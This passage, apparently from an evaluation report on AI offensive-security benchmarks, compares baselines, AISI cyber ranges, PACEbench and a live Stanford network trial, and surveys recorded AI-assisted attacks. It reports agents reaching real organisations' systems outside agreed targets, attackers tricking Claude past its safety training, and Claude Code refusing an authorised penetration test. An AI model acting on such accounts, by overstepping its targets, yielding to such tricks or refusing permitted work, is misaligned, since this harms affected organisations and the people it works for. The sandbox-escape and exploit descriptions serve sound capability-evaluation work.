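The predictions were only partly right. GPT-6 Astra did best on Easy tasks and solved no Elite ones, but it did better on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were nearly the same in all three lower bands, so the predictions did not indicate where it would succeed. GPT-6 Astra's nine-point gap between Medium and Hard could be chance if the bands are small. It may also be that the features that make a system hard for people do not make it equally hard for models. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* had already described an earlier scoring system as a way of making a judgement, not as an objective score. The total and the comparison between models are therefore more reliable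 than a claim that a model has reached the "Hard" level.

GPT-6 Astra's successes included previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely used database and in a browser's JavaScript engine. In the browser test, Irregular switched off the sandbox for web content, so a complete attack on an ordinary browser would have needed a second flaw. Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

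Real systems also change, so results stay comparable only for a limited time. Irregular fixes the tasks and software versions in a "snapshot", and it compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time, because a vulnerability may become public between tests. Otherwise, the same model can get quite different scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol earlier succeeded at 19 of 197 tasks, or 10%, compared with 15% in the later test. GPT-6 Astra's 38% is two and a half times the later figure, which is the valid comparison, but four times the earlier one.

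### What can replace Metasploit as the baseline

When no module exists, c in the formula for a standalone run is zero, so Metasploit scores zero. This score is certain before the test begins, so it provides no information about Metasploit or the agent.

In one FrontierCyber run, GPT-5.6 Sol had to break out of a sandbox. It looked through the software's public code history and found a fix that the developers had added 55 minutes before the run began. It suspected that the installed version still had the flaw, worked out an exploit, and had the flag within five hours of the fix. The developers did not release the repaired version until four days later. No Metasploit contributor could reasonably have published a module in that time.

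Evaluators should still check whether Metasploit has a module for each task. It may have one for a few of the older kernel flaws in ExploitGym and for the FrontierCyber tasks that use old software versions. Metasploit can be a fair baseline only on tasks that have a module. For the rest, evaluators should record its result as "not applicable" instead of 0%.

A fuzzer is a reasonable non-AI baseline for the early stages. It can often reach ExploitBench's Tier 4, so an agent that stops there has not clearly done more than a fuzzer could. For the later stages, researchers have written programs that generate exploits without a language model, but according to Wang and colleagues, these often assume a single type of flaw or disabled protections. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lee and Brumley ran such a program. One would be worth trying on the ExploitGym tasks with protections off, where those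 assumptions are most likely to hold.

Human exploit writers would be the most informative baseline, but none of the three tests has a measured human score, and the published substitutes are rough. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley is chief scientist, says getting from Tier 4 to Tier 1 typically takes years of specialised training. Irregular estimates that one of the database exploits GPT-5.6 Sol found would take an experienced practitioner several days. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 flaw in its contest. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's runs, three on each flaw, cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each of its 18 successes. The sevenfold gap doesn't measure how much cheaper the model is than an expert, because the bounty is what Google will pay, not what an expert's time costs.

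A real human baseline would be expensive because few people have the skills and each task can take days. A sample of perhaps 20 tasks would still be useful if the experts had the same materials as the agent. The evaluators would have to set the limit in hours instead of turns, which have no human equivalent, and report how the score grows with time. They could start with the contest flaws in ExploitGym, which people are known to have exploited.

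Earlier models are much easier to test. Using the same coding agent on ExploitGym, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 15 successes and its Mythos Preview had 157. Comparing a model with an earlier one measures change and can reveal that an apparently new capability already existed. Irregular reports that the older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol found in its first FrontierCyber test. However, this comparison cannot show how either model compares with a skilled attacker, and evaluators have to rerun the earlier model on the same tasks with the same budget.

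Graded stages don't depend on an opponent. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Haiku 4.5 ran code on any ExploitBench flaw in the standard harness, but GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 13 flaws and Haiku on none. That difference would matter to someone judging how soon a successor might succeed. The stages have to be designed for each type of target, though, and those for V8 would not fit a database or a phone.

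## Networks, defended systems and recorded attacks

A working exploit, whether it comes from Metasploit or the agent itself, usually gives an attacker control of one machine. In most intrusions, the attacker also has to find a vulnerable machine among many secure ones, look for passwords on it, keep track of where each password works, and use that machine to reach others, all without setting off alarms or crashing anything. A benchmark task with one target and one known flaw tests very little of this.

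### Success over many steps

If an attack needs n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the attack is pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a ten-step attack only 35% of the time.

| Success per step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 72% |

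The formula allows the agent one try at each step, but real agents can often repeat a step that failed. With one retry, a step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of finishing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. The agent can retry only if it notices the failure. If it notices only half of its failures, the chance of finishing all ten steps is 57%.

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 studies and found that agents are bad at noticing failures, according to Help Net Security. Agents often accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, and they also attach information to the wrong machine, account or password. Such mistakes break the formula's assumption of independence, because an agent with a wrong belief about which password opens which machine may fail at every later step that depends on it.

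The reviewers recommend that a separate check, rather than the model that carried out an action, decide whether the action succeeded. They also want agents to record where each password came from, whose it is, when it expires and where the agent may try it. Their evidence is limited because most of the studies used exercises or laboratory networks, and only five dealt with how an attacker keeps access over time. The reviewers used ChatGPT to help find and screen studies, but people made the final decisions. They did not keep their exact search queries, so nobody can fully repeat the search.

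### PentestEval and the cost of each stage

The 31% success rate that the review cites for complete attacks comes from *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which rebuilt 12 web targets from real security incidents. Most of the targets require several attacks in a row. Fixed tools collected the initial information about each target, and the researchers tested language models on the five stages that follow: listing possible weaknesses, discarding those that do not apply, deciding what to attack next, writing the attack, and repairing it if it fails to run.

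In the test of complete attacks, every AI system used GPT-4o and had three runs at each target, or 36 runs in all. Converted from percentages to runs, the results are:

| Method | Successful runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT with human experts | 14 | 39% |
| PentestGPT, automated | 11 | 31% |
| Simple pipeline, one stage after another | 11 | 31% |
| Nuclei, with no AI | 4 | 11% |
| VulnBot | 2 | 6% |
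| PentestAgent | 1 | 3% |
| Pipeline with the experts' list of weaknesses | 18 | 50% |
| Pipeline with the experts' filtered list | 19 | 53% |
| Pipeline with the experts' choice of what to attack | 24 | 67% |

VulnBot and PentestAgent, both designed to work without human help, did worse than Nuclei. Without Nuclei as a baseline, a reader might have taken their scores as evidence of a small but real contribution from AI.

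The last three rows show where the simple pipeline failed. The largest gain, from 11 successful runs to 18, came from replacing the model's list of weaknesses with the experts' list. A one-day test that supplies the CVE description gives the agent much of this information. Even with the experts' choice of what to attack, a third of the runs failed because GPT-4o still had to write a working attack.

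The models were also poor at deciding what to attack next. They tended to judge each weakness separately and overlook that some attacks had to come before others. Yang and colleagues compared the models' priorities with the experts' on a scale where 1 means full agreement. The nine models averaged 0.25, and ranking the weaknesses by CVSS severity alone scored 0.245.

Unlike the Illinois studies, PentestEval also ran Metasploit on its own, with a stated rule for choosing modules. For each attack that the models had to write, a script searched Metasploit by CVE identifier, product name and description, and ran a matching module if it found one. The script achieved the intended effect in 5.6% of cases, compared with an average of 26% for the models.

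The formula for a standalone run helps explain the 5.6%. Yang and colleagues report that 8.3% of Metasploit's attempts ran without a syntax error. If this means the script found a usable module in 8.3% of cases, then c × s was about 0.08 and r about two thirds. Metasploit would then have lost mainly because it had no suitable module. That is plausible, since 83 of the 291 weaknesses in the 12 targets have no CVE identifier and some steps, such as logging in with a weak password, need no exploit. The gap of 20 points is therefore better evidence than the Illinois zero that models can attack things Metasploit does not cover, but it is weak evidence about tasks for which a good module exists.

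The 31% figure is a poor guide to current agents because GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models have had very different results in tests on larger networks.

### The UK institute's networks

AISI first adapted public capture-the-flag tasks. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and poorly represented how defenders monitor a network. The institute therefore started building its own cyber ranges.

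One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* gives AISI's estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in six of ten in May. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

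The model scored much higher on single tasks. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Under the pⁿ formula, finishing 32 steps 30% of the time requires 96.3% reliability at each step, and finishing 60% of the time requires 98.4%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the score. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the success rate doubled, since the 95% intervals for the two versions run from 11% to 60% and from 31% to 83%. The solution to Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

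The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network. In December 2026 AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building the range took five months and that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
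|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. All the runs were on one network, so they show that the models can reliably compromise that network, but not how many others the models could compromise.

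Zero Energy has no planted route to the goal, unlike most benchmark tasks. The models started on a machine running Kali Linux, without internet access or passwords, and had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. A test that measures only whether an agent can choose and configure a Metasploit module could not have revealed it.

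Several things made the attack easier than it would have been in a well-run company. The network had automatic protection on its machines and encrypted or signed its internal traffic, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had to turn off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so some of its flaws may have been public by the time of the test. A standalone run of Metasploit could easily check whether any of those flaws already had a module that worked on this network.

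A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They could therefore skip attacking an exposed server, the stage that Metasploit and Nuclei cover best. Mathur reports that AISI will test the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review Zero Energy's security design, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. Both points are reasonable, because Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. These would complicate an attack but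 also give the attacker more possible ways in.

### Defences that block or report attacks

A defence can stop an attack or alert someone who will. A web application firewall does the former. It inspects requests to a website and blocks those that look like attacks. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, tested seven models on 17 single flaws, then on networks with several machines, on attacks in which one machine led to the next, and on three flaws behind such firewalls. Four of the models had these pass@5 scores:

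| Model | Single flaws | Several machines | Chained machines | Behind a firewall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 26% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 35% | 26% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |

The other three models did worse, and none got past a firewall. One of the figures for GPT-5-mini must be wrong. Liu and colleagues give it an overall score of 0.185, but applying their weights to the four scores in the table gives 0.244. That would put it slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they name as the best model with 0.241.

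The drop from single machines to networks is more informative than the scores of zero. Several models could exploit one particular flaw when the vulnerable machine was the only target, but none could when there were other machines to choose from. The firewall tasks were unusually hard because the firewalls were up to date and had no publicly known weaknesses, so a model had to find a new way past them. There were only three such tasks, so models of widely different ability could all score zero.

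Liu and colleagues concluded that the models of the time did not yet pose a general threat. That may have been fair in 2025, but Zero Energy has since superseded it as a description of what AI can do. Their results still show how much a score on single, undefended machines can overstate performance elsewhere.

Alarms are harder to include in a test because they matter only if someone acts on them. If each action has a 1% chance of alerting a defender, an attacker will go unnoticed 61% of the time over 50 actions but only 13% of the time over 200. Retrying failed steps, which raised the chance of finishing a ten-step attack from 35% to 90%, could therefore hurt an agent on a network with an attentive security team. Most tests that compare agents give them several attempts and ignore any alerts they would cause.

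Leaving out defences probably favours tests built on exploitation frameworks. Security software makers have had more than 20 years to learn to recognise Metasploit's standard payloads, so a payload that opens a session on an unprotected benchmark machine may never run on a company laptop. Xu and colleagues switched off antivirus software for their AutoAttacker tests. The Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy with protection switched on, but there was no security team to receive an alert. The NCSC says the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

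In a better test, evaluators would install ordinary security software on the targets and record, for every run, whether the attack worked and whether the software blocked or reported it. Running Metasploit alone on the same targets would show whether the agent was detected less often than the framework. The review also recommends measuring how often an agent locks users out of their accounts or disrupts a service, how quickly defenders respond, and whether the agent undoes all its changes.

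These measures should also include whether an agent stays within the agreed targets, since agents under test reached the systems of real organisations in 2026. Professional testers seem wary of unsupervised agents. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* reports a survey by the testing company Cobalt in which 98% of testers said they used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision. The survey measured trust, which may reflect doubts about an agent's caution as much as its skill.

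### Agents and professionals on a live network

Researchers from Stanford University and the security company Gray Swan compared AI agents with professional testers on the network of Stanford's computer science department, which had about 8,000 machines (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*). Ten testers each had ten hours to find, exploit and document vulnerabilities, starting with a student's access rights and a machine running Kali Linux. The agents worked under the same conditions and with the same instructions.

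The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. When a scan found something worth investigating, ARTEMIS started a new sub-agent to look into it while the others kept working. On average it ran almost three sub-agents at once, and sometimes eight. It was still reporting vulnerabilities after eight and a half hours, longer than any of the people or other agents.

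Several of the other systems had done well in the laboratory, so the trial is a rare test of whether laboratory results hold on a real network.

| System | Laboratory result | Result on the live network |
|---|---|---|
| Incalmo | Captured a target asset in 37 of 40 networks | Ranked below ARTEMIS |
| MAPTA | 76.9% of XBOW's web applications | Refused the task |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 67.3% of the same applications | Stopped after 17 minutes |
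| Claude Code | Best existing system in the CHECKMATE study | Refused the task |

Laboratory results were poor predictors of performance on the live network, where MAPTA did nothing despite having beaten Codex on the XBOW applications. The agents fell short for reasons other than a lack of hacking skill. Claude Code refused to start when it ran Claude Sonnet 4, although the same model worked without refusals inside ARTEMIS, and Codex stopped early. Benchmark tasks are short and have a clear end, so an agent doesn't need to decide whether to continue for another nine hours.

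Jones concludes that existing benchmarks underestimate what AI can do because evaluators test models in harnesses that are too weak. The refusals and early stops support his conclusion. But the team that designed ARTEMIS also ran the comparison, and Gray Swan sells AI security testing. Other developers might have got better results from their own systems with instructions written for those systems. The trial also covered a single network, where luck in choosing which machines to examine could easily change a participant's rank.

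ARTEMIS's discoveries included servers that still had their default passwords and a shared folder it could write to without permission. Benchmarks made of CVEs leave out mistakes like these. ARTEMIS also found serious flaws in the remote-login services of research servers, flaws of a kind closer to what such benchmarks contain.

Jones says that agents can outperform professionals at a fraction of the cost. A full cost comparison would have to include the time people spend checking the agents' reports, because clients have to investigate even the false ones.

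### Attacks on record

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign. According to Anthropic, the attackers relied mostly on common open-source testing tools, and what they built themselves mainly connected those tools to the model. Outside security researchers questioned the account, partly because Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let others confirm it. Anthropic also said the attackers had to trick Claude past its safety training, but Jones reports that ARTEMIS needed no such tricks.

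Google's threat researchers described a wider range of cases in a September 2026 report, covered in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In one case, an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours. In another, an espionage group that Google links to China combined language models with Burp Suite (a web testing toolkit) and Phalanx (an open-source testing framework). When the report came out, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

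Two months later, Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) described a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw that the patch fixes, writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement. This is the one-day setting with a patch instead of a CVE description. ExploitBench also supplies the patch, so it resembles this setting more closely than a test based on Metasploit modules does. However, exploit_agent targets web applications, and Brumley warns against extrapolating ExploitBench's results to them.

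The server also held password-guessing scripts and data stolen from victims. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations were affected or establish that an exploit written by the system was responsible for the theft. The find shows that attackers have built and used such a system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system works.

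Other attackers use AI testing tools that anyone can download. The FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using one of them, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors since at least August. Google has also seen attackers use PentAGI, which combines AI agents with more than 20 established tools. Cyber Security News' *PentAGI* lists Metasploit among those tools. A test that lets the agent use Metasploit therefore matches recorded attacks more closely than one that doesn't.

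According to Google, attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but their tools now exploit these weaknesses faster and on more targets. Google says the tools also "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. That judgement is subject to a selection effect, since analysts can describe only the attacks they discover. Noisy agents and operators who leave a server exposed will be over-represented, and there may be quieter agents that nobody has recognised as AI.

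Google also reports large numbers of broken AI-generated exploits, the problem Beardsley warned about. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online that did not work as described, and security researchers had to check each one. Counting published exploits would therefore overstate what attackers can do with AI.
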